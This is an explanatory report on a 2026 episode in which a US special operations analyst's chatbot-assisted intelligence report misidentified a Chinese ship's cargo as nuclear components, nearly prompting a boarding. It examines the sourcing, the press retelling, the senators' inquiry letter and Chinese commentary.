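# How a chatbot-assisted SOCPAC analysis misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026

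## The command, the war with Iran and the terms of intelligence work

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC), a military headquarters in Hawaii, asked an AI chatbot what a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report (the cargo report), which circulated across the US military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials found the error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by the broadcaster CNN (the CNN article), made the episode public on 18 September. It relies on four unnamed sources, and the press reports that followed mostly retell it.

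### SOCPAC and its chain of command

SOCPAC plans and directs US special operations (missions by small, specially trained units) across Asia and the Pacific. Its headquarters are at Camp H.M. Smith, a Marine Corps base overlooking Pearl Harbor. SOCPAC says its area covers 51% of the globe and contains 60% of the world's population.

SOCPAC's parent is US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which trains and equips special operations forces from all the armed services. SOCPAC carries out missions under US Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which covers Asia and the Pacific. *Theater Special Operations Command*, an archived SOCPAC page from 2017, describes SOCPAC as part of SOCOM but "under the operational control" of the Pacific command, meaning that the Pacific commander assigns its tasks. That commander, Adm. Samuel Paparo in spring 2026, reports through the Secretary of Defense to the President.

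SOCPAC's public pages describe its missions but not its intelligence staff. In US joint headquarters generally, a directorate called the J2 handles intelligence. Its analysts seldom collect information themselves. They interpret what other agencies have gathered, such as intercepts, satellite images and shipping documents, and write reports for the commander and the officers who plan operations. These reports can also go over classified networks to readers in other commands, who may know nothing about the analyst except the name of the headquarters.

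The Middle East is outside SOCPAC's area. US forces there come under US Central Command (CENTCOM), a separate regional command that has its own intelligence staff and ran the naval operations against Iran. CENTCOM did not immediately reply when the news agency AFP asked about the episode, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at SOCPAC, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that SOCPAC did not answer CNN's request for comment.

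No published source explains why a Pacific headquarters was reporting on a ship in the Middle East. The ship may have crossed the Indian Ocean on its way there, SOCPAC may have been following it because it was Chinese, or CENTCOM may have asked for help. These are guesses, though the orders US forces received in April 2026 make the first fairly plausible.

### The war and the shipping bound for Iran

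The war began around the end of February 2026. AP's *Joint Chiefs chairman* (2026) described 16 April as "almost seven weeks into the war", and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that a US missile hit an Iranian school in late February. The Pentagon named its campaign Operation Epic Fury. Iran later agreed to a two-week ceasefire, but peace talks failed, according to Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and Caine give update from Pentagon as US blockades Iran* (2026). The United States then targeted Iran's sea trade.

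A naval blockade closes an enemy's coast to ships of every country, including neutral ones. On 12 April, CENTCOM announced in *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026) that it would stop all traffic into and out of Iranian ports from the next morning. Ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz to other countries' ports could continue. Over 10,000 troops took part, and the Navy had 16 warships in the Middle East. Surveillance and intelligence operations gave the crews information on the vessels they met, according to *Over 10,000 US Troops Are Enforcing the Iran Blockade* (2026).

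On 16 April, three days into the blockade, Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that forces outside the Middle East would join it. He singled out Paparo's Pacific forces, which would pursue "any vessel attempting to provide material support to Iran", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *US can intercept any Iran-linked ship globally, Caine says* (2026). SOCPAC is part of Paparo's command, so from that day tracking suspicious cargo bound for Iran was also part of the Pacific command's work. This gives context for the cargo report but does not explain it, because Caine was describing operations in the Pacific area and the Chinese ship was in the Middle East.

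On the same day, the Navy issued a notice to merchant crews through the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which passes security warnings to shipping. The notice, JMIC's *Blockade Update* (2026), defines contraband as goods that are destined for an enemy and may be of use in armed conflict. US forces could capture contraband bound for Iran anywhere outside neutral territory. They could also stop and search any vessel they suspected of carrying contraband, wherever it was.

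The Navy divided contraband into two classes. Absolute contraband covers goods with an obvious military purpose, and the list includes "Nuclear Weapon Components" alongside missiles and ammunition. Conditional contraband covers many ordinary industrial goods, including steel, carbon fiber, machine tools, microelectronics and heavy trucks. Many of these are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Navy would capture machine tools and electronics only if circumstances pointed to a military end use. The notice's conditional list also has a nuclear entry for materials with civilian applications that could help in developing a weapon. Its examples are high-strength aluminum, maraging steel (a very strong alloy whose uses include centrifuges) and specialized electronics.

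An analyst's description of a cargo could therefore change its classification. A crate of aluminum tube was conditional contraband at most, but if a report described it as part of a nuclear weapon, it counted as absolute contraband and no further question about its use arose.

The first seizure came on 19 April, when a US destroyer ordered the Touska, an Iranian-flagged container ship, to stop in the Gulf of Oman. The crew ignored six hours of warnings and five warning shots. The destroyer then fired nine inert rounds into the engine room, and Marines roped down from helicopters and took the ship, according to a Pentagon briefing (Lopez, 2026, *Joint Force Enforces Maritime Blockade in Gulf of Oman, Globally*). Maritime security sources told Reuters that the ship was likely carrying dual-use items (Saul, 2026, *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use*). According to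 shipping data, the Touska had recently made several stops at Zhuhai, in southern China (Phillips, 2026, *China-linked route exposed after US seizes Iran-bound ship*). Iran called the seizure piracy and a breach of the ceasefire.

Within three days US forces had taken two more ships, both in INDOPACOM's area. The Tifani was a tanker carrying about 2 million barrels of Iranian oil, and the Majestic X was in the Indian Ocean. In early June, INDOPACOM (2026) announced that US forces had boarded another ship there, the Davina, a stateless vessel under US sanctions. It promised more action against ships supporting Iran "wherever they operate".

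Between 13 April and 18 June, when the first blockade ended, CENTCOM turned back more than 140 ships, disabled nine that refused to comply, and let through over 50 carrying humanitarian aid. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) gives these totals and announced a second blockade from 14 July.

Some boardings were mistaken. On 28 April, Marines boarded the commercial ship Blue Star III in the Arabian Sea because they suspected it was heading for Iran. They searched it, found that it wasn't, and let it go (Shafaq News, *US redirects 39 ships, Iran says 52 bypass blockade*, 2026). Boardings on suspicion were fairly ordinary by then, and a mistaken one delayed a merchant crew by some hours.

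The military's reaction to the cargo report looks less strange in this context, because a report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship fitted what the forces were looking for. Warships and boarding teams were already on station, the Navy had published a rule that named nuclear weapon components, and the Touska had just come from a Chinese port with suspect cargo.

The contraband notice may not have applied to the reported cargo. Published accounts place the cargo report in the spring, during the war, but give no day or month, so it may have appeared before the blockade and the notice existed. The CNN article also did not specify where the ship was bound, as The Straits Times noted, and nuclear components bound for a country other than Iran were not contraband under the notice.

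The ship's nationality also set this case apart. The Touska was Iranian, the Davina had no flag, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the two tankers as Iranian "dark fleet" ships, meaning ships that evade sanctions and shipping rules. None of them belonged to a nuclear-armed power. Lillis and Cohen pointed out that boarding a Chinese vessel could have led to armed conflict between the United States and China.

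### From raw material to a commander's decision

Intelligence officers call material "raw" until someone has judged what it means. Raw intelligence about a cargo ship is likely to be of three kinds, each with a different weakness.

The manifest lists a ship's cargo, with its shippers and receivers. It is the only one of the three that directly describes what is on board, but the descriptions come from the shippers, who may be brief, vague or dishonest. A hypothetical entry that reads "industrial valves" would fit a desalination plant and a uranium enrichment plant equally well.

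An intercept is a phone call, message or other electronic signal that an agency has picked up. Governments usually classify the resulting intelligence, called signals intelligence, because publishing it would show the other side what they can intercept. An intercept can connect a shipment to a buyer not named on the manifest. It can also be a fragment of a conversation in which neither person says what the goods are.

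Ship-tracking data is open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from publicly available material. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and commercial services collect the signals, which is how Saul could give the Touska's last reported position to the minute. The data can also be used to check government claims. L'Orient Today's *US says nine vessels turned back in 48 hours* (2026) reports that tracking data appeared to contradict CENTCOM's statement that no vessel had got past its forces in the first 48 hours of the blockade. But crews can switch off their transmitters or send false positions, and even a correct position doesn't show what is in the containers.

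Analysis means putting these together. An analyst first checks that the manifest, the intercept and the track all concern the same ship and voyage. The next step is to find out who the companies are, what they make and whether anyone has linked them to a weapons program. The analyst then has to identify the goods, which may take an engineer, since an ordinary valve and one fit for enrichment work can differ only in their alloy or tolerances. The hardest step is working out which of an item's possible uses is the intended one. A day after the Touska was boarded, with the ship in US hands, Reuters's sources would say only that it was likely to hold dual-use items. Calling a cargo "components of a nuclear weapons program" is a much stronger claim and needs evidence of the goods' specification, recipient and purpose.

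The SOCPAC analyst used a chatbot at this stage of the work. A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions using a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many chatbots can also search documents and use them in their answers. The training makes the answers equally fluent whether they are true or false. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when the model presents it as fact without support in its sources.

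Not every chatbot error fits that definition. If the manifest listed a dual-use item and the chatbot took it for a weapon part, that would be a bad inference from real evidence, which human analysts also make. If nothing in the manifest or the intercepts pointed to nuclear work, the error would be a hallucination in the full sense. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* uses the word "hallucination" for the episode, but CNN's sources described a misidentification of the cargo, which could be either. Knowing what the ship was carrying would help most in deciding between the two, but CNN could not determine this.

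In both cases the remedy is for the analyst to check the output against the manifest and the intercepts. People often accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The analyst's conclusion goes into a report with a standard layout. The intelligence agencies have written rules, called analytic standards, on how such a report should treat its sources and uncertainty. When the report circulates, its readers mostly see the conclusion and a short description of the evidence for it. They do not ordinarily have the manifest, and some may lack clearance for the intercepts, so a carefully argued report and a careless one can look much the same to them.

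A commander who receives such a report can have the ship watched and ask for more intelligence, question the crew by radio, order the ship to turn around, or board it. Waiting for more intelligence is the safest choice if the report is wrong, but if it is right, the cargo may reach port, where a boarding team is of no use. The commander therefore has to plan on the basis of the report while people are still checking it, and in this case aircraft were already in the air. With the Blue Star III, the search showed whether the report was right, with little harm. Searching a Chinese ship to find out was far more dangerous. The alternative was to check the report against its underlying material, which officials did only shortly before the planned boarding.

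## How the false report was made, according to CNN's sources

Lillis and Cohen describe their four sources only as people familiar with the episode. All four spoke of a plan to intercept the ship, but CNN cited fewer people for several other details. A post on the technology news site Slashdot, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), quotes the opening of the CNN article at length, including its attributions. Schuler summarizes the analyst's use of AI more fully, as does Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), which also quotes a television appearance by Cohen.

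| Step | Sources behind it |
|---|---|
| The analyst asks a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest | Unclear |
| The chatbot combines open-source and signals intelligence and misidentifies the cargo | Unclear; one source called the finished report "entirely false" |
| The analyst uses AI again to write a standard intelligence report | Unclear |
| The report circulates across the military | Probably the four cited for the plan to intercept |
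| The military plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel prepare to board | Two |
| Military planes are in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| Officials look closer and find the error | Unclear |
| The report "almost started a war" | One |

Three different people, then, described forces getting ready or already moving. It is less clear how many described the analyst's work with the chatbot, the part that would explain the error. Raw Story appears to credit all four sources with the analyst's query, and *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026) credits four with the whole account. That is too broad, since CNN had only two sources each for the boarding preparations and the flights. Raw Story may be right about the query, or it may have repeated the number of sources for the plan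 to intercept.

### From the manifest to the wrong cargo

The analyst started with intelligence about the ship's manifest, but the three summaries differ on whether this was the manifest itself. Raw Story says the analyst asked the chatbot to analyze the manifest, while Schuler describes intelligence "related to" the manifest and Ornedo describes intelligence reporting on it. The manifest would have given the chatbot the shippers' own descriptions. For a report about the manifest, someone would already have selected from those descriptions, and perhaps translated them, and could have introduced a mistake before the analyst used the chatbot. It is somewhat more likely that the analyst had reporting about the manifest, since two of the three summaries point to it.

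Nobody has published the analyst's question, and its wording could matter a good deal. If the analyst asked "Could any of this cargo be used in a nuclear weapons program?" rather than "What is this ship carrying?", the correct answer for many dual-use goods would be yes. An analyst in a hurry could then have turned "could be used" into "is for", in which case the worst mistake would be the analyst's. CNN's account suggests otherwise, because officials reportedly found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. But "misidentified" is a summary by people describing the exchange afterward, and only the exchange itself would show whether the chatbot or the analyst drew the wrong conclusion.

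The chatbot then combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached its conclusion about the cargo, according to both Schuler and Ornedo. This could have happened in at least two ways: the analyst may have pasted intercepts and public records into the chatbot, or the chatbot may have been connected to classified files and searched them itself. An analyst who pasted in the intercepts could have compared them with the answer, while one using a connected chatbot may never have opened them. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, a detail that would have narrowed the possibilities.

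It is also unclear whether the signals intelligence concerned this ship, its owner, one of the companies on the manifest, or another shipment with a similar description. A chatbot that combined an intercept about one shipment with the manifest for another would misidentify the cargo even though both sources were genuine. Combining them also makes the result harder to check, because a reader may assume that the public records and the intercepts independently support the conclusion when perhaps neither does.

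The result was the claim about nuclear weapons components. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false", which is a stronger statement than that the evidence did not support it. Officials could have established the lack of support by reading the manifest and the intercepts. To know that the claim was false, they needed to know enough about the cargo to rule out weapons components. They may well have known. A clear manifest entry for a harmless product would be fairly good evidence, and the source may have declined to tell CNN what the product was. But no published account describes an inspection, so the safer reading is that officials found the identification to be wrong by a method they have not disclosed.

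### The write-up and its readers

The analyst used AI a second time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. It is unclear whether this was the same chatbot. Nothing in the published account suggests that the analyst gathered more evidence in between, so the report was probably based on the same material as the chatbot's first answer.

The second use did change the form of the analysis. Schuler writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A colleague who saw the claim in a chat window would have known to be careful with it, but the same claim under the headings of an intelligence report would look like the work of a headquarters. If the first answer included a qualifier such as "possibly", the rewriting may also have dropped it. That is a guess, since neither the answer nor the report is public, but it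 would help explain why readers took the claim so seriously.

Lillis and Cohen write that the report then went out across the military and "immediately set off alarm bells". Ornedo also describes the distribution as wide. Neither account lists the commands that received the report or names whoever approved its release, and the analyst is the only person linked to writing it. The public account doesn't show whether a supervisor read the draft and also missed the error, or whether a single analyst was able to send a claim about nuclear weapons to much of the military without review. These failures would need different remedies.

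The report's readers probably did not know that the analyst had produced it with AI's help. According to the passage that Slashdot quotes, officials "found" this out only shortly before the operation, which suggests that the report carried no prominent notice. This inference rests on the word "found" alone, and a notice may have gone unread or been lost as the report passed between headquarters.

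### The planned boarding and the late check

The plan to intercept the ship is the best-sourced part of the story, but military staffs draw up many plans that commanders never use. The preparations are better evidence of how far things had gone. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said planes were in the air.

The presence of planes does not by itself show that a boarding was imminent. In the passages that other outlets quote, CNN's sources did not say what kind of planes they were or what they were doing. Marines had boarded the Touska from helicopters, but a plane near a suspect ship could be there to watch it, protect a boarding team or relay communications. A surveillance plane might have been flying hours before anyone planned to board, and perhaps even on an ordinary day with no cargo report. It is also unclear from the account whether a commander had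 approved the boarding or was still waiting to decide.

Officials examined the report more closely "only just before the planned operation". They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had the cargo wrong, and the military called off the boarding. It would be useful to know which they discovered first. Learning that a chatbot was involved may have prompted someone to recheck the manifest. Or someone may have found the mismatch through an ordinary check of the report against the manifest, and learned of the chatbot only after asking the analyst where the claim came from.

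It is also unclear why anyone checked the underlying intelligence. A headquarters might do so routinely before sending armed people onto another country's ship. If so, the military had a safeguard that worked, although later than anyone would like, and it would probably catch the next false report too. If instead one doubtful officer happened to ask a question, the outcome depended on who was on duty that day. People who treat the episode as a near disaster tend to assume the discovery was largely luck, but the published account does not support that explanation over a routine check.

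One source went further and told CNN that the report "almost started a war". War would have followed only if the error had gone unnoticed, a commander had ordered the boarding, China had responded with force, and the United States had answered in kind. The source may have had good reasons for thinking this likely, such as knowledge of a Chinese warship nearby, but the quotation includes none. Lillis and Cohen themselves wrote only that an operation "could have risked" such a conflict.

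### What is not public

The gaps in the account are mostly the facts that an outsider would need to test it:

- The date, beyond the spring of 2026.
- The ship. With a name and a date, anyone could look up the vessel's track, its owner and its port calls, and ask the shippers what they had sent.
- The real cargo, the best clue to whether the chatbot misread real evidence or invented the claim.
- The chatbot, including who made it and whether it could search classified files.
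- The analyst's prompts and the chatbot's answers, for both uses of AI.
- Who reviewed the cargo report, if anyone did, and who released it.
- Who found the error, what made them look, and which documents they compared.

The military presumably has much of this information already. The chat record, if the system kept one, would show how the false identification arose, and the finished report would show how much of the chatbot's wording survived. The ship's owner or the Chinese government could also disclose the ship's name, if they know which ship it was. The boarding never happened, so the crew may not know that anyone planned it.

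### How the story changed in retelling

KESQ, a California television station, posted the CNN article at 16:55 UTC on 18 September. Raw Story published its own version 72 minutes later. Schuler, The Straits Times, Ornedo, Torres and the technology site Engadget all followed before midnight UTC. That left little time for new reporting, and they all credited CNN.

Several outlets described the planned operation as more violent than CNN had. The summary line of Engadget's article, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), says the United States nearly attacked the ship, and Raw Story wrote of a near "shooting war" with China. Both present the worst outcome as the expected one. CNN's sources described preparations to board. A boarding can turn violent, as the shots into the Touska's engine room showed, but it can also end like the search of the Blue Star III,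 after which the crew went on their way.

The single source's remark about war also became a stronger claim as other outlets repeated it. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* and Bolt's (2026) *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* state it as fact in their headlines. The Daily Beast, in a line under Ornedo's headline, wrote that "insiders revealed" it, which implies more than one source. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* kept quotation marks around both of the source's phrases in its social media title, but the title did not show that one person had said them. Most of these examples are headlines or summary lines, which editors often write, and the text can be more careful. TechSpot's summary, for example, describes the military as nearly moving to intercept the ship.

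Some accounts also changed who made the report. According to CNN's sources, an analyst asked a chatbot a question, accepted its false answer and had it written up. *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship*, by Barrientos, says a chatbot "fabricated" the nuclear cargo report. Torres says a chatbot generated it, but the next paragraph describes it as an analyst's creation. Bolt's summary refers to the limits of "autonomous systems", although nothing up to that point was autonomous in CNN's account. The Straits Times made the opposite error in its summary line, which says the analyst misidentified the cargo and leaves out the chatbot, although the headline does mention AI.

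Ornedo's headline presents Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy as what nearly started the war, a cause that CNN's sources did not clearly give. The strategy dates from January, a few months before the episode. It may have encouraged the analyst to use a chatbot, but none of the quoted sources says so, and an analyst could have started using one well before January.

*AI Error Nearly Led U.S. Military to Intercept Chinese Ship* (2026), published by the Los Angeles radio station KABC, has the same headline, opening summary and picture as Mariana A's (2026) article for a station in Spokane. Their summary is accurate, but the two pages count as one piece of evidence, and even dozens of such pages would all rest on CNN's reporting. Three days after the CNN article, Greenbaum (2026) was more cautious, using "seemingly" in the headline of *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'*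 and "reportedly" in the summary.

As of early December 2026, no other outlet appears to have confirmed the episode through its own sources, and no published correction to CNN's account has been found. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. The lack of a correction is weak evidence for CNN's account, because most people who could contradict it would have to discuss classified intelligence to do so.

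### How much weight four unnamed sources can bear

The article's two named reporters know who their sources are and can judge whether those people were in a position to know what happened, but readers cannot. "Familiar with the episode" could describe an officer who helped plan the boarding or someone who heard about it in a meeting a month later.

Whether the sources learned of the episode separately matters more than how many there were. Suppose, for illustration, that a source is three times as likely to describe a plan to intercept the ship if the plan was real as if it was not. Accounts from four people with separate knowledge would then multiply the odds that the plan was real by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If all four had read the same internal summary, their accounts would multiply the odds by little more than three, because any mistake in the summary would reach all of them. CNN's sources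 probably fall somewhere between these cases. Only one person mentioned both the boarding team and the planes, which is mild evidence that the sources had partial views of an operation rather than having all read one document.

The same reasoning suggests that CNN's account of the military's preparations is more reliable than its account of the analyst's conversation with the chatbot. Preparing to board a ship involves crews, planners and commanders in several places, and any of them could be a source. Only the analyst took part in the conversation, so unless the analyst was among CNN's sources, the sources must have learned of it from the analyst's explanation, a chat record or whoever investigated. They may also have all learned of it from the same place, and if all four were repeating one investigator's finding, their accounts would be about as reliable as that investigator's.

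The sources may also have had motives that shaped their accounts. CNN quoted people who were unhappy with the military's rush to adopt AI, including one who said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". It is unclear how many of the four sources share that view, but a critic of the policy would have a motive to bring the story to reporters and stress the chatbot's part in it. Blaming the chatbot would also suit a supervisor who had approved the report without reading it closely. These motives wouldn't make the story false, but they are reasons to be more careful about the chatbot's share of the blame than about the halted boarding.

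An earlier dispute from the same war shows how such blame can shift. After a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, critics quickly suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) then cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed humans. The cases differ because suspicion of AI in the school strike grew out of reports about its use in other operations, whereas CNN's sources described a particular query and wrong answer. But Albergotti's sources were also largely unnamed, and people inside the military could have an interest in clearing the software, just as others have an interest in blaming it.

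The dispute over a 2025 boat strike in the Caribbean is a better guide to which kinds of claim hold up. The Washington Post, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth had ordered a special operations commander to "kill everybody". The White House called this an "unsubstantiated lie". CNN (2025) reported that by 2 December the White House had admitted that US forces carried out a deadly double strike on an alleged drug boat, and was pointing to a Navy admiral as the person responsible. Officials eventually conceded that the strike happened, which many people had witnessed or seen on video, but who had ordered what stayed in dispute. If the government ever gives its own account of the Chinese ship incident, the easiest details to confirm will probably be the flights and the boarding team. Disagreement is more likely over what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered and who let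 the report go out.

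## What the Pentagon, Congress and Chinese commentators have said

Schuler notes that neither the Pentagon nor SOCPAC responded to CNN's questions about the cargo report. Neither appears to have issued a statement since, so most of the official record consists of letters from members of Congress asking for facts.

### The Pentagon's silence and the general case for AI

Officials may have stayed silent to preserve secrecy, or because they had less to lose by ignoring a story about an unnamed analyst. The administration does deny damaging stories when it wants to, as it did over the 2025 boat strike, but that story accused Hegseth personally.

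Two CNN journalists connected the network's article with other news from the administration. Jake Tapper shared it alongside Trump's announcement of a ban on CNN reporters at the White House, writing "I'm not sure which of these news stories so distressed the president". Aaron Blake contrasted the article with a Pentagon post promising that the United States "will continue to be AI dominant". Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026) reports both remarks but gives no evidence that the ban or the post was a response to the CNN article.

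Officials have defended the military's use of AI in general terms, in statements that don't address the ship. They argue, in a passage of the CNN article quoted by Slashdot, that the United States can't afford to fall behind because it might one day have to fight China or another adversary that uses AI to stay ahead. Hegseth made a similar case in January, when he promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Trump and some key allies have also opposed drastic limits on AI development, according to The Straits Times, though they were rejecting warnings about AI escaping human control.

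The argument applies to the ship only if an occasional false report is acceptable in exchange for speed. Someone defending that view could point out that officials caught the error. The Maritime Executive takes roughly this view of the outcome, calling it "merely a misuse of resources", and says the ship continued on its commercial voyage. It adds that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it. Patty Nieberg, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, also blamed people who are "too lazy to check".

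If careless users are at fault, the Pentagon could train its analysts better and keep adopting AI at the same pace. But checking takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save, and an analyst who rereads every intercept behind a chatbot's answer may save little more than typing time. Pressure to work faster can therefore discourage checking even if nobody tells analysts to skip it.

### The senators' letter

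On 21 September, three days after the CNN article, three Democratic senators released a letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The senators were Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles the defense budget. Targeted News Service carried the opening of Reed's news release, and the Indian news agency IANS quoted the letter at length in *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

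The senators asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the aborted boarding and a US strike in Minab, Iran. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments and can read classified files. For the Minab strike, an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The senators also wanted investigators to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, and they called for more public disclosure of the findings.

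The request for access matters because Hegseth could block an investigation. An inquiry into the cargo report would need intelligence and sensitive operational plans. The Inspector General Act lets a defense secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that needs either, if the secretary judges this necessary for national security. The secretary must then give Congress the reasons.

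There is some reason to ask about undisclosed failures. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but it gives no number or examples. An inquiry limited to targeting could miss many of them. If an analyst circulated a chatbot's false claim but no commander acted on it, the mistake might not count as a targeting failure, even though the analyst made the same error as at SOCPAC.

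The letter does not confirm CNN's account. The senators cited "public reports" about Minab but only "a public report" about the ship, presumably the CNN article. They attributed the aborted operation to "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence that SOCPAC had distributed, and later called both incidents "potential mistakes". Reed's office used no such qualifier in the title of its news release, which refers to "Faulty AI-Assisted Intelligence & Operations". The legal news service Law360 was more cautious in its summary of *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, writing that the Pentagon's priorities "may have resulted" in faulty operations.

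This wording doesn't show whether the senators knew more than CNN had published. Warner's post gives him access to classified briefings, and a senator who had heard about the episode in one could not say so in a public letter and would usually cite a news report instead. The letter therefore adds very little to the evidence that the episode happened as CNN described.

### Whether adoption outran governance

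The senators cited the two incidents in support of their broader and growing concern that the agencies had "prioritized acceleration of AI capability adoption and 'experimentation' over effective governance". The quoted word "experimentation" appears to refer to Hegseth's January speech. The senators also pointed to the administration's revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 presidential directive on AI in national security, and to the Pentagon's AI strategy, which in their view treats governance requirements as obstacles. They compared this to the Silicon Valley motto "Move Fast and Break Things".

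The complaint is plausible, but the public facts about the ship don't establish it. To connect the policy with the cargo report, an investigator would need to find a safeguard that would have applied to the analyst under the earlier rules but did not apply in spring 2026, such as a required human review, a label for AI-assisted reports or a limit on which chatbots could handle intercepts. If the analyst instead ignored a rule that was still in force, restoring the old memorandum would not obviously have prevented the error. The rule could also have been formally in force while analysts took the Pentagon's enthusiasm as a sign that nobody would enforce it. That would support the senators' view fairly well, but it would be difficult to prove.

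They also wrote that strong professional rules should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", particularly when a report could prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No method of producing intelligence meets that standard, with or without AI. A more practical standard would require more checking as the possible consequences grow, so a report that might send armed personnel onto a Chinese ship would need more than almost any other.

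All three senators had taken positions on military AI before the episode became public. In March, Warner and five colleagues, including Coons, questioned six AI companies about their dealings with the Pentagon (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The administration had already designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use the company's systems without restrictions. Anthropic is almost certainly the "leading U.S. AI vendor" that the September letter accuses the Pentagon of harassing. In June, Coons and Reed introduced a bill to set up a framework for the Pentagon's use of AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

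The senators' criticism therefore predates the ship incident. They may still be right about why the cargo was misidentified, but their letter is better evidence of how the incident fitted an existing dispute than of what went wrong at SOCPAC.

### The House request and the status of any investigation

On 29 October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, also raised the episode, writing to Trump mainly about his own use of chatbots. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they cited press accounts of a December 2025 meeting at which Trump "spent hours" talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president.

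Raskin and Garcia cited the ship as another example of AI misuse, along with the strike on the Iranian elementary school. They wrote that the near-miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The word "easily" goes beyond CNN's wording, and nothing in Wilkinson's account suggests that the two representatives had evidence apart from the CNN article.

They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the White House's rules for keeping chatbot inputs and outputs, its contracts with AI companies, its security measures and any past chatbot incidents that had raised concerns. The last item might include the ship incident, but a White House representative would probably not know what an analyst in Hawaii had typed into a chatbot. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

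The request's focus on records may prove more useful than its remark about war. The law that Raskin and Garcia invoked covers the records of the president and White House staff, not those of a military headquarters. For government agencies, the National Archives advises keeping AI use and its results as records when staff rely on them for decisions or official business, according to Wilkinson. Each agency decides when a use is a record rather than a personal convenience. An exchange that led to a circulated intelligence report seems clearly to be a record.

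If SOCPAC followed this advice, it should still have the analyst's prompts and the chatbot's answers, and an inspector general could ask for them. If the analyst used a commercial chatbot on a personal account, those records would be harder to get, because the military might never have had a copy.

It is also unclear whether any inspector general has opened an inquiry into the cargo report, or whether SOCPAC or its parent commands carried out their own review. An internal review seems likely, given how far the boarding preparations had gone, but the military would probably classify it. The five lawmakers cannot compel testimony or documents by themselves, because all belonged to the minority party, which cannot issue subpoenas without votes from the majority.

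Even a prompt investigation might not have produced a public report by December. In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general took about eight months to publish findings on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. Reed and the Republican chairman of his committee had requested that inquiry together, but only Democrats signed the letter about the ship.

### Commentary in China's state-run press

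The Chinese reaction most directly relevant to the ship is a 20 September article in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The article, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), quotes two Chinese analysts but no government official. It is unclear whether China's foreign ministry has commented elsewhere.

Feng takes the facts from CNN and does not give the ship's name, owner or cargo. Feng's summary differs from most others in saying that the analyst had the chatbot combine open-source material with secret signals intelligence "about the ship's manifest". This may only be a loose paraphrase. If it is accurate, the United States had learned about the manifest at least partly from intercepts, and the analyst was probably working from reporting about the manifest rather than from the document.

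Shen Yi, who directs a research institute on cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that AI attracts the US military because it shortens analysis, improves target identification and speeds up decisions. Shen said the danger comes when speed is put ahead of verification. Shen called US-China cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for crisis management, and said neither country would have to share core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Shen said the priority should be mechanisms that keep a technical failure from growing into a security crisis.

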